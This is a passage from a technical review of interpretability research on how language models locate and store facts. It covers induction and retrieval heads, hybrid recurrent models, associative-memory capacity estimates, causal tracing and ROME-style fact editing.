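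*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights then fell to chance at predicting synthetic token sequences. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) got a weaker result in *Beyond Semantics*. Their prompts repeated one token many times, with random tokens in between, and ended with the repeated token. They measured serial recall, the tendency of a model to give probability to the tokens that had come right after the repeated token earlier. In four transformers, they disabled 1, 10, 50 or 100 heads. Disabling induction heads had a larger effect than disabling random heads in 13 of the 16 comparisons. The largest difference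 was in Llama-3.1-8B with 100 heads disabled, where the average probability fell by about 0.0002 from a starting level of roughly 0.001. Other heads or mechanisms must therefore produce much of the effect.

A second experiment in the same study is closer to retrieval. The prompt contained five three-token episodes, which shared a middle token but each had their own first and last tokens. The prompt then repeated the first two tokens of one episode, and the model had to predict the third. Most models gave the right token the highest probability, with smaller peaks for the last tokens of the other episodes. Disabling induction heads often spread the probability more evenly over the five last tokens, as expected if those heads had been selecting the right episode.

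Serial recall alone doesn't show that a model uses attention, which is why the interventions matter. Bajaj and colleagues also found serial recall in Mamba, which has no attention heads. Disabling the 5 percent of Mamba's internal channels that contributed most to recall reduced it by 98 percent, while disabling random channels reduced it by 6 percent. When 10 percent were disabled, however, random channels also did serious damage.

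For longer texts, *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identifies a small set of "retrieval heads" that copy relevant tokens from the input to the output. According to the paper, these heads are the main reason a model can pass the needle-in-a-haystack test, which requires finding one odd sentence in a long document. *DeCoRe* (2024) reports that the factual consistency of Llama3-8B-Instruct's news summaries fell sharply as researchers disabled more of these heads. The correlation between the consistency score and the number of disabled heads was −0.93, compared with −0.94 for random heads. These similar correlations don't show that the harm was equal, because a correlation measures how steadily a score falls, not how far. *DeCoRe* describes the decline with random heads as gradual and highly variable, which suggests that retrieval heads matter more, though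 disabling almost any heads seems to do some harm.

### Models with only a little attention

Removing all attention from an ordinary transformer would prove little, because nothing else in it moves information between positions. Hybrid models allow a fairer test. They replace many attention layers with recurrent ones, or run both side by side, so information from earlier text can reach the answer through either type of layer.

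Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested two hybrid models, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They had a model process some text, then kept either the key-value cache or the recurrent state, reset the other and asked a question. When the text was a small dictionary or a list and the question asked for one item, keeping only the cache preserved 64 to 98 percent of normal accuracy, while keeping only the recurrent state preserved none.

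The results reversed with an instruction such as "Answer only in French". The recurrent state alone preserved 70 to 80 percent of the model's normal accuracy in using the right language, while the cache alone preserved only about 1 percent. With just the cache, the model could still name French as the requested language, but it did so in English. With just the recurrent state, it tended to accept "sleep" as part of a list that contained "bed", "pillow" and "dream" but not "sleep". The state seems to keep the gist of a text but not the exact items.

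Resetting half of a model's memory might cause failures simply because the model never encounters that condition in normal use. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99 percent of cases, the answer contained the dictionary entry from the first text, in the language requested in the second. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) also finds that attention and the recurrent layers have different roles in Qwen3.5. Disabling attention did more harm to answering questions from the text, and disabling the recurrent layers did more harm to predicting ordinary prose.

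Still, purely recurrent models can recall some items, as Mamba's 97.8 percent shows. The score of zero may mean that a hybrid learns to rely on attention for recall, rather than that a recurrent state is incapable of it.

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, asked what a hybrid matches when it has to work out the cue itself. A simplified version of their test uses two stories. In the first, the ball belongs to Alice, line 14 places Alice in the office, and the question is where the ball is. In the second, Alice is in the garden and line 14 places Bob in the kitchen. The researchers copied the vector at the final position from the first story into the second. If that vector held a finished answer, the model should favour "office"; if it held the name Alice, "garden"; and if it held a line number, "kitchen".

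In two of the hybrids, the vector acted mainly as the name until the last attention layer, and as the answer after it. It also carried a weaker trace of the line number. When the researchers moved Alice to another place in the second story, the answer changed to her new location. In Nemotron-H, a hybrid from Nvidia, that location ranked first among seven candidates 86 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent by chance. Attention accounted for 95 percent of the step from name to answer in that model, although only four of the 28 layers that move information between positions use attention.

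In some hybrids, however, the recurrent layers after the last attention layer could also look up a fact. Writing a different fact into their memory multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7, and the effect depended on the name, not the line. This meets the four conditions for retrieval without using attention, though the effect is modest.

### Using attention to search a library

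If attention queries represent the information a model needs, they should also work as search queries for text outside the prompt. *Retrieval from Within* (Hoffer, Blau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system called INTRA, which uses the model T5Gemma2. The model's encoder turns documents into vectors, and its decoder writes the answer while its attention heads read those vectors. Normally, a separate search program chooses the documents.

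INTRA gives the decoder a question and ten passages from a keyword search, then compares the query vectors from the decoder's attention layers with 759,000 stored Wikipedia passages. For each query vector, it finds the best-matching vector in a passage, and it ranks passages by the sum of these best scores. The decoder then answers from the top four passages, plus the best passage from the keyword search.

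INTRA beat all the conventional search methods in the comparison when questions required several passages and the same decoder wrote the answers. On HotpotQA, 48.8 percent of its answers matched the reference exactly, against 43.4 percent for the best alternative. It was slightly behind on Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough, with 53.7 percent against 55.1. A plausible reason for the advantage on multi-passage questions is that the passage with the answer often has few words in common with the question, so a search for text similar to the question misses it.

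The paper's title describes retrieval as "an intrinsic capability" of these models, which slightly overstates what the experiment shows. Hoffer and colleagues first trained the decoder to answer questions from encoded passages. They then froze it and trained about 164,000 additional weights on questions with the correct passages marked. These weights define some extra input tokens and determine how to combine the layers' queries. That is very little training for a search engine, so most of the matching ability must already have been in the model. But INTRA also replaces softmax with a sum of best matches and ignores how the decoder would have blended the passages. The experiment therefore supports the claim that queries and keys are useful for finding information, but it doesn't test whether the heads return a single item.

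### Heads that do something else

Besides the heads that read from a fixed position, some heads combine information from the whole prompt. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes one in transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. Each process has its own probabilities for which token follows the current one, and the model has to infer which process generated the prompt. A single pair of neighbouring tokens isn't enough to tell, so the head averages information about all the pairs into one vector that identifies the process. An earlier layer first has to encode the pairs nonlinearly, since otherwise the average would reveal only how often each token occurs. This head doesn't meet the condition that the output be a selected item, because the vector it produces didn't exist anywhere in the prompt.

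A third group of heads puts much of its weight on the first few tokens, almost regardless of what they are. Researchers call those tokens attention sinks. They are useful because a softmax head's weights must add up to one even when no key matches its query, whereas Brösamle's exact-match heads return zeros in that case. If the value at the first token is close to zero, a head that gives it 95 percent of the weight outputs almost nothing. For that prompt, the head fails the conditions about matching and about content, however concentrated its weights are. The same head might do a proper lookup in another prompt that contains a match.

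Heads that do retrieve can also become less precise as the prompt grows. Suppose the right key scores 12 more than every other key. With 4,096 tokens in the prompt, it receives about 98 percent of the weight, but with 131,072 tokens it receives only 55 percent. The output then mixes in more information from other tokens, even though the right key matches as well as before. Gong and Zhang, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, suspected that attention causes a similar problem in tasks where a model must recall the item N steps back. Performance on these tasks drops as N increases.

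It is less clear how much this dilution matters in practice. The remaining 45 percent is spread over more than a hundred thousand values, which may largely cancel out. A head can also compensate with longer vectors, since ten times as many competing tokens require a score gap only 2.3 larger. Brösamle's softmax model found a seven-digit number almost perfectly in up to 16,000 tokens of repeated filler, though this is an easy test. Dilution alone would also affect all parts of a prompt equally, but Bajaj and colleagues found that recall was weakest for episodes in the middle. They suggest that attention sinks may favour early items by biasing which earlier occurrence an induction head selects. But Mamba and other recurrent models had position biases too, so attention can't be the whole explanation.

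## How can a weight matrix hold facts, and how many?

If a prompt asks which continent Kenya is in, attention can't find "Africa" in the prompt because it isn't there, so some weight matrix has to turn a vector for Kenya into one that makes "Africa" more likely. A single weight can do this in principle, but models seem to spread each fact over many weights and use each weight for many facts. This affects how many facts they can hold and how cleanly they can recall them.

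### One weight, one fact

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an idealised MLP layer that recalls where the Golden Gate Bridge is. They assume that the model has features, which are directions in the residual stream that each represent one thing. They also assume that each neuron, meaning one entry in the MLP's hidden vector, responds to exactly one feature. The layer then works in three steps:

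1. The first matrix adds the "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" features together in one neuron, which becomes large only if both are present.
2. The nonlinear function removes weak values, so "Bridge" alone has no effect.
3. The second matrix has a large weight from that neuron to the "in San Francisco" feature, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

The weight in the third step holds the fact. Other weights from the same neuron can hold other facts, such as the year the bridge opened.

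This layer would meet all four conditions for retrieval. The weight exists before the prompt, the neuron responds only to the right cue, the output is the associated fact, and changing the weight changes the answer. The layer also resembles attention, with the first matrix supplying the keys and the second the values. Unlike in attention, the keys and values are fixed, and the neurons' activations don't have to sum to one.

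Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, points out a difficulty with this reading. The same arithmetic in any matrix multiplication can be described as inputs triggering stored outputs or as each output combining all the inputs. To separate the two, Beckmann suggests dividing the largest weight leading into an output feature by the sum of all the weights leading into it, ignoring signs. A ratio near 1 would mean that the output depends almost entirely on one input, as in recall. Beckmann has not yet tried this on a trained model.

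### Many facts in the same weights

Real features rarely line up with single neurons, because a model needs far more features than it has neurons. The usual explanation is superposition, in which features are directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. Two random directions in d dimensions have a dot product of around 1/√d, or about 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096. (Beckmann and Queloz quote an estimate that 100,000 directions fit into 100 dimensions with every pair within 2 degrees of a right angle. That is impossible, since some pairs would have to be more than 5 degrees off, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions does grow exponentially with d.)

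Overlapping features interfere with each other, just as overlapping keys do. Models can tolerate this interference if only a few features are active at once and the nonlinear function removes the weak ones. A fact is then part of how the whole matrix responds to a certain direction, and no longer corresponds to one weight.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, worked out how many associations a matrix can hold this way. They give every input a random vector e_i of length one, give its correct output a random vector u_i, and store all the pairs in one d × d matrix:

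W = Σ u_i e_iᵀ

This is the outer-product memory from the discussion of linear attention, but with fixed weights. To recall an association, we multiply the matrix by an input vector and choose, of all possible output vectors, the one with the highest dot product with the result. Nichani and colleagues prove that the matrix can hold a number of associations proportional to d², its number of weights, up to logarithmic factors. If the vectors had to be exactly at right angles, it could hold only d.

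Suppose d is 1,000 and the matrix holds 10,000 associations. By the earlier estimate of N/d, the retrieved vector contains about ten times as much noise as signal, measured by power. But the noise is spread over 1,000 dimensions, so it adds only around √N/d, or 0.1, to the dot product with any one output vector. If we score each answer by this dot product, the right answer scores about 1, and the best of the 9,999 wrong ones typically scores about 0.4. With 100,000 associations, the noise in each score rises to about 0.32, and the best wrong answer usually scores higher than the right one.

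The matrix alone therefore doesn't return a stored item cleanly, since most of its output is noise. The item can be identified only by comparing the output with a fixed list of candidates. A language model makes such comparisons when it scores its vocabulary at the end, and nonlinear layers can remove some of the noise before that.

The d² result also assumes that every input has its own output. If many inputs share one, as dozens of countries share "Africa", the capacity of a single matrix can fall as low as d. But one step of gradient descent on a simple loss is enough to produce the construction, and it still works if each weight has only a few bits of precision. When Nichani and colleagues trained such matrices, the number of associations they could hold with at least 99 percent accuracy grew as predicted.

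An MLP with m neurons can hold a number of associations proportional to md, again up to logarithmic factors. The proof constructs an MLP whose first matrix is random and whose second is a sum of products like the one above. Each stored output contributes in proportion to the kth power of the overlap between its input and the cue. With k = 3, an overlap of 0.1 contributes only 0.001. Steeper functions raised the capacity of Hopfield networks in the same way. Adding neurons therefore lets an MLP hold more facts, even if the residual stream stays the same size.

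*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a construction that needs fewer weights. The earlier one needed 10 to 104 times as many to store the same number of facts. The paper also proves that any MLP, after its hidden features are rescaled, is exactly a Hebbian memory, which is another name for an outer-product memory. The MLP's output equals a sum of its own outputs on a set of example inputs, each weighted by how similar that example is to the current input.

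That identity holds for almost any sufficiently varied set of examples, whether or not the MLP saw them in training, and it would also hold for an MLP that had learned to add numbers. So, as with the Hopfield equation for attention, we can write the computation as a memory without knowing whether it retrieves anything.

### Attention weights or MLP weights

A real question contains a subject, a relation and other words. Nichani and colleagues imitate this with prompts in which one subject token and one relation token appear at random positions among noise tokens, followed by an end marker. The model must give the answer for that pair. With S subjects and R relations, it has S × R facts to learn. No two relations share an answer, so a capital, for example, can't also be a president.

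A single transformer layer must first find the two useful tokens, using its heads' query and key matrices. It can then produce the answer in two ways.

A transformer can store facts in the output weights of its attention heads. One head attends to "Kenya" and adds 1 to the score of every answer Kenya has under any relation, such as Nairobi, Africa and the shilling. Another attends to "capital" and adds 1 to the score of every capital, such as Nairobi, Paris and Beijing. Nairobi then scores 2, while everything else scores 1 or 0. Alternatively, the heads can copy the vectors for "Kenya" and "capital" to the final position, where an MLP layer turns their sum into "Nairobi".

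Nichani and colleagues prove that both methods can reach 100 percent accuracy if the number of relevant weights, in attention or in the MLP, grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. The attention method also needs a residual stream wide enough to hold the lists. In trained models of many shapes, the number of facts stored grew in proportion to the total number of weights. With 1,024 facts, a model could have a smaller MLP and larger attention layers, or the reverse, and still recall nearly all of them. But attention could not shrink below the size needed to pick out the subject and relation.

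An attention layer can thus store facts as well as read the prompt. A head can find "Kenya" by matching a query with a key, then output something about Kenya that appears nowhere in the prompt. Adler's experiment showed that the query and key matrices can hold learned associations about which tokens to attend to. Here the value and output matrices hold the answers. The architecture doesn't require attention to only read the prompt while MLP layers store the facts, though that common picture may describe trained models well.

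The attention method differs from an ordinary lookup because no weight links "Nairobi" to the combination of "Kenya" and "capital". Instead, the answer is the word that appears on both the subject's list and the relation's list. This works only if relations don't share answers. Asked where Napoleon was born, a layer of this kind would give both Ajaccio, the correct answer, and Paris a score of 2, because Napoleon was buried in Paris and many other people were born there. The same weakness led small attention-only models to predict "keep in bay". An MLP layer avoids this problem because it receives the subject and relation together and can respond to the pair.

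We can test whether a model stores facts in its attention weights or its MLP by replacing the MLP. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) trains a transformer on prompts that contain one key token among junk tokens, then swaps its MLP for one that holds different facts. If the answers follow the new MLP, the attention weights can't have memorised the old facts. With a large enough MLP, the answers matched the new facts at least 99 percent of the time. The task is easy in one respect, since it has no separate relation, but the result shows that a transformer can use attention to find the key token and the MLP to store the fact.

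Garcia and colleagues found that an MLP that recalls facts correctly on its own can still fail inside a transformer. Attention leaves some weight on the junk tokens, so the MLP receives a slightly wrong key. If the right answer scores only slightly above the alternatives on clean keys, this error is enough to change the result. In their experiments, the transformer became accurate only when the MLP scored the right answer well above the alternatives. The number of facts the weights can hold in practice therefore also depends on how precisely attention selects the relevant tokens.

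### Learning the relation before the subject

Nichani and colleagues also prove that, when there are many more subjects than relations, a simplified model with linear attention and perpendicular vectors first learns to use the relation and ignores the subject. At that stage, if asked for the capital of France, it would give the capital of a random country.

One experiment used 16 subjects and 4 relations, with 8 possible answers per relation. At first the model spread its probability over all 32 answers. It then narrowed this to the 8 that fit the relation and stopped improving for a while before learning to use the subject. The model probably learned to use the relation first because each relation appears in a quarter of the prompts and each subject in only a sixteenth. A model with softmax attention and random vectors also went through a stage of using only the relation.

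The paper calls this the "hallucination" stage because the answers are plausible but wrong. The associative memory uses only half of the cue, so it returns a mixture of everything that matches that half. Large models make similar errors when they produce a false date or name, but the experiment doesn't show that those errors have the same cause.

A model that can hold the facts also won't necessarily learn them in training. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, analysed the first three gradient steps of a similar one-layer model, which had to find one marked token in a sequence and name its partner. For short sequences, the model could reach nearly the best possible capacity with little more data than it takes to see every token once. For long sequences, it needed either more weights or more examples, because attention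 is spread equally over all tokens at the start of training. In a sequence of 100 tokens, the marked one gets only a hundredth of the attention.

### How many bits per parameter?

The theory describes how capacity grows, but not how much a trained model holds. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) made the standard early estimate in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, or weights, on invented biographies. Specifying a university chosen at random from 300 takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2, bits. Adding gender, birth date, birth city, subject of study and employer brings the total to about 47.6 bits per person. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in varied wording, the models held up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3.

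At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. That is enough for about 290 million of these biographies, not counting the names. Allen-Zhu and Li believe it is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Their estimate assumes that those texts contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, which Allen-Zhu and Li did not measure.

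A model can reach two bits per parameter under good conditions. With only 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to about one bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special token to the start of the useful text, to identify it as a web address might, reduced that loss to a factor of 2.

Allen-Zhu and Li also removed the MLP layers altogether. With 1,000 exposures, attention-only models still reached about 2 bits per parameter, though with 100 exposures they lost more than a third of their capacity. This supports the theorem that attention weights can hold facts, but it doesn't show that they do so in models that also have MLP layers. The next section looks at which layers ordinary models use.

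Nichani and colleagues prove that any system that memorises N random answers, each drawn from M options, needs at least about N log₂ M bits. Any efficient store would therefore need to grow in proportion to the number of facts, whatever its internal form, so we shouldn't read the steady 2 bits as evidence for outer products in particular.

Later estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *How much can language models memorize?* (2025) puts the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. It measures everything a model retains about random data, which has no pattern to learn, so it doesn't test whether the model can answer a question. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses a similar method on small transformers that memorise random labels, and gets about 0.78 bits per parameter. Capacity per parameter therefore depends on the data, the model and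 the training.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) measured correct answers instead of bits, testing 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The questions ranged from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. This is compatible with models storing a fixed number of bits per parameter, because there are far more obscure facts than famous ones, so a model has to store many more facts to answer a few more questions.

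Some of Li's models use only part of their weights for each token. Their accuracy depended more on their total number of parameters than on the number used per token, as we would expect if the idle weights held facts about other things. But Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which probably makes the link between size and accuracy look more consistent than it is.

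Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest one-layer model that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They tuned the training carefully and allowed up to 40,000 exposures. For 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, the layer needed 4,617 weights, which is more than ten facts per weight. The required residual stream width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts, so they describe capacity as exponential in width.

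However, that count leaves out the embedding table, which gives each token its starting vector. The table had a row for every entity and contained about 99 percent of the weights. If we include it, the larger models held 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to the 2024 estimate. In these models, training could adjust the vectors, so much of the information could go into the table. Nichani and colleagues had kept the vectors random and fixed, so their layers had to hold the facts.

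Another experiment by Basareh and colleagues supports this explanation. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but changed how many entities the facts involved. With 9,216 entities and one relation, the residual stream needed only 6 entries. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the table was much smaller and the stream needed 45. Counting all the weights, the capacity was about 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second, so moving the facts out of the table and into the layer changed the capacity per weight only modestly.

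Models also needed less width when the facts had a pattern. In one dataset every relation was symmetric, like "is a sibling of", and the training data included both directions of each fact. From 360 facts upwards, memorising these facts took a smaller model than memorising the same number of unrelated ones, so the models can't have stored each direction as an independent entry. With less thorough tuning, the advantage disappeared.

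## Which layers of a trained model hold its facts?

In principle, a transformer can store facts in its attention weights or its MLP weights, so we have to look inside trained models to see which they use. Most experiments point to MLP layers in the first half of the network, working at the last token of the subject's name. But these experiments show where a model needs information about the subject more reliably than they show where it stores the fact. In some models, early attention layers matter too.

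### What makes an MLP neuron respond

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied what activates MLP neurons (their keys) and what the neurons then output (their values) in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer language model and found the 25 sentence openings in the training text that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the openings. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial. One neuron in the first layer, for example, responded to text ending in "substitutes". Patterns based on topic were more common in later layers, where one neuron in layer 16 responded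 to text about television shows.

Geva and colleagues interpreted each value by multiplying it by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every possible next token. They then took the opening that activated the neuron most and checked whether the token that followed it was the top-scoring one. The tokens matched for almost no neurons in layers 1 to 10 and for up to 3.5 percent in the later layers, compared with 0.0004 percent by chance. The difference from chance is strong evidence of a link between keys and values, but more than 96 percent of neurons had no match. The early layers may use a different encoding, which this method would miss.

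A single neuron also rarely determines a layer's output. A typical input activated 10 to 50 percent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any neuron in it. The output is usually a blend, so it fits poorly with the condition that retrieval return a selected item. The patterns concern which word comes next, and a neuron that responds to television shows may not hold any facts about them.

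### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied facts directly. They developed causal tracing, which measures how much a correct answer depends on each internal state of a model. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the method works as follows:

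1. Run the model normally and record all its internal vectors.
2. Add random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "Space Needle" and run the model again. It can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one vector, at one position and layer, to its recorded value. The rest of the computation continues from there.

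The effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second.

Across 1,000 facts that the model could recall correctly, noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 percent to about 8.5 percent. Restoring the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a large effect, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from there.

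A restored vector contains everything that earlier layers have added to it, so Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of attention and MLP layers separately. Restoring one layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more. Ten layers are a fifth of the network, so these results identify only a broad band of layers.

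Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP layers were necessary by restoring the subject's vector at one layer while holding all MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values. Restoring the vector at an early layer no longer helped, but restoring it at a later layer helped about as much as before. The answer must therefore depend on what the MLP layers in between do to the subject's vector. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values produced no such change.

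Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLP layers recall properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact. But the last subject token was not always decisive. In "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and in "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi".

Tracing alone can't confirm this proposal, because an MLP layer that held no facts about the subject would also have a large effect if it converted the name into a form that later layers need.

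### Rewriting one fact

If an MLP layer is an associative memory, we should be able to replace one of its entries. Meng and colleagues tried this with Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the second matrix of one MLP layer, W, as a memory. The key k is the vector of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value v is what the layer should output there. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

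1. It places the subject after 50 short random texts and averages the neuron activations to get k.
2. It uses gradient descent to find an output v that makes the model answer "Paris", while keeping its predictions after "Space Needle is a" roughly the same.
3. It adds one outer product to W so that the matrix returns v when given k:

W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the directions in which other keys tend to lie. If C were the identity matrix and k had length one, ROME's update would be the delta rule from linear attention at full strength. Including C reduces the damage to other entries. Suppose k is (0.6, 0.8) and the other keys have 100 times as much power along the first axis as along the second. The delta rule would change what the key (1, 0) returns by 60 percent of the correction v − Wk, while ROME would change it by less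 than 1 percent.

Meng and colleagues tested the method by inserting false facts, one at a time, from a dataset they built called CounterFact. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more likely than the old one. Generalisation is the same measure for paraphrased prompts. Specificity uses similar subjects for which the old answer is correct, and is the share of prompts where that answer remains more likely than the new one. The results for GPT-2 XL, in percent, were:

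| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary training on the new fact, one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

On GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model from EleutherAI, ROME scored 99.9, 99.1 and 78.9. These scores only show which of two answers is more likely. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer was 98 percentage points more likely than the old one on the edited prompt but 63 points more likely on paraphrases, so the edits weakened somewhat when the wording changed. The edited models could still use the new fact in other contexts. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it did not also assign the physicist Robert Millikan to medicine.

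ROME worked best when applied at the last subject token, and its generalisation peaked at layer 18, close to where the MLP effect had peaked in tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. They also noted that the edits work in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", a limitation relevant to the reversal curse.

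An edit can also do damage that CounterFact doesn't measure. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 2,048 entities arranged in rings, with relations such as "two places clockwise". The model's internal vectors also formed rings. Editing a single fact with ROME distorted these rings and made the model worse at recalling other facts. The farther the edit moved an entity, the more it distorted the rings. Nishi and colleagues found similar distortions for the days of the week in Llama and Mamba models. We wouldn't expect such wide effects if each fact were an isolated entry. But this is a demanding test, because moving one entity in a ring contradicts many other facts.

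### Edits work in the wrong layers too

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. For each fact, the researchers traced the effect of the MLP layers and then used ROME to edit the fact at nine of the model's 28 layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the largest effects.

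In GPT-J, the size of the tracing effect at a layer was a poor predictor of whether editing that layer would succeed. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits the model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent. For many facts the tracing effect was largest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits in layers 4 to 9 still changed those facts.

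Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. Edits at layer 6 achieved 99 percent of the possible improvement on average, and edits at every other tested layer except the last achieved more than 96 percent, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored the edits on paraphrases or similar subjects, and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing helped most in a task designed to resemble it, where they edited the model to give the true answer despite noise added to the subject, but it still explained only about 3 percent more of the variation.

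Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where someone can change the model's answer. An edit to one layer may override what the other layers contribute. The researchers still accept the evidence that the last subject token is important.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proposes that a rank-one edit to an MLP layer can change the answer by opening a dormant pathway, one that had no effect on the answer before, whether or not the layer stores the fact. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a similar problem with attention, where editing a single head seemed to show where a behaviour was located, but editing other heads worked as well. ROME therefore shows that an MLP layer in a real language model can hold a fact that someone writes into it, but it is much weaker evidence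 that training had put the original fact there.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) suggest that edits succeed by changing one necessary step among several. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first found the earliest layer at which they could freeze the vectors for "Angela Merkel" and still get "German". On average, this was about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. They then bypassed as many of the earlier layers as possible, filling the gaps with vectors from the same kind of prompt about Bill Gates, where the answer would be "English".

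The shortest paths Hochman and colleagues found had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the starting vector as a step. In about 80 percent of cases, they also found a longer alternative path that ended in later layers. They therefore call the view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading".

That is a good argument against assigning each fact to one layer, but Meng and colleagues had already described a build-up over several layers. The paths also weren't very scattered in Llama, where two-thirds skipped no layers. Each step included both attention and MLP, so some steps may only have prepared the name for later ones. It is also unclear whether the models use the alternative paths without intervention.

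How narrowly we can locate a fact also depends on the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer is made up of many smaller networks, called experts, and only a few are used for each token. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) reports that restoring one particular expert in layer 44 of a Qwen3 model helped factual recall more than restoring a comparable one. In Mixtral, no single expert stood out this way, only the whole set of active experts.

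### Recall without attention

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, repeated the tracing and editing experiments on Mamba-2.8b, a recurrent model with neither attention nor MLP layers. In each Mamba block, one path brings in information from earlier tokens and another controls how much of it gets through. An output matrix then writes the result to the residual stream.

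They swapped the subject for another one instead of adding noise. For example, replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé changed the model's answer from "basketball" to "soccer", and they measured how far restoring a state brought "basketball" back. Across 400 facts, the important states were again at the last subject token in the early and middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in later layers. The path that brings in earlier tokens had large effects only at the end of the prompt, much like attention in GPT-2 XL. But no part of the block had a strong effect only at the subject, whereas MLP layers in transformers do.

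ROME worked in all three matrices that Sen Sharma and colleagues tried, over a wide range of layers, and worked best in the output matrix. As with transformers, a successful edit doesn't prove that the matrix originally held the fact. But the experiments show that a model can recall facts without attention, and that the importance of the last subject token isn't unique to transformers.

Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that this pattern arises because the model reads text in one direction and can't identify the whole subject until the end of the name. If so, the pattern might disappear in a model that reads in both directions. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied two such models, LLaDA and Dream, which generate text by gradually filling in blanks. They compared LLaDA with Llama-3-8B and Dream with Qwen2.5-7B.

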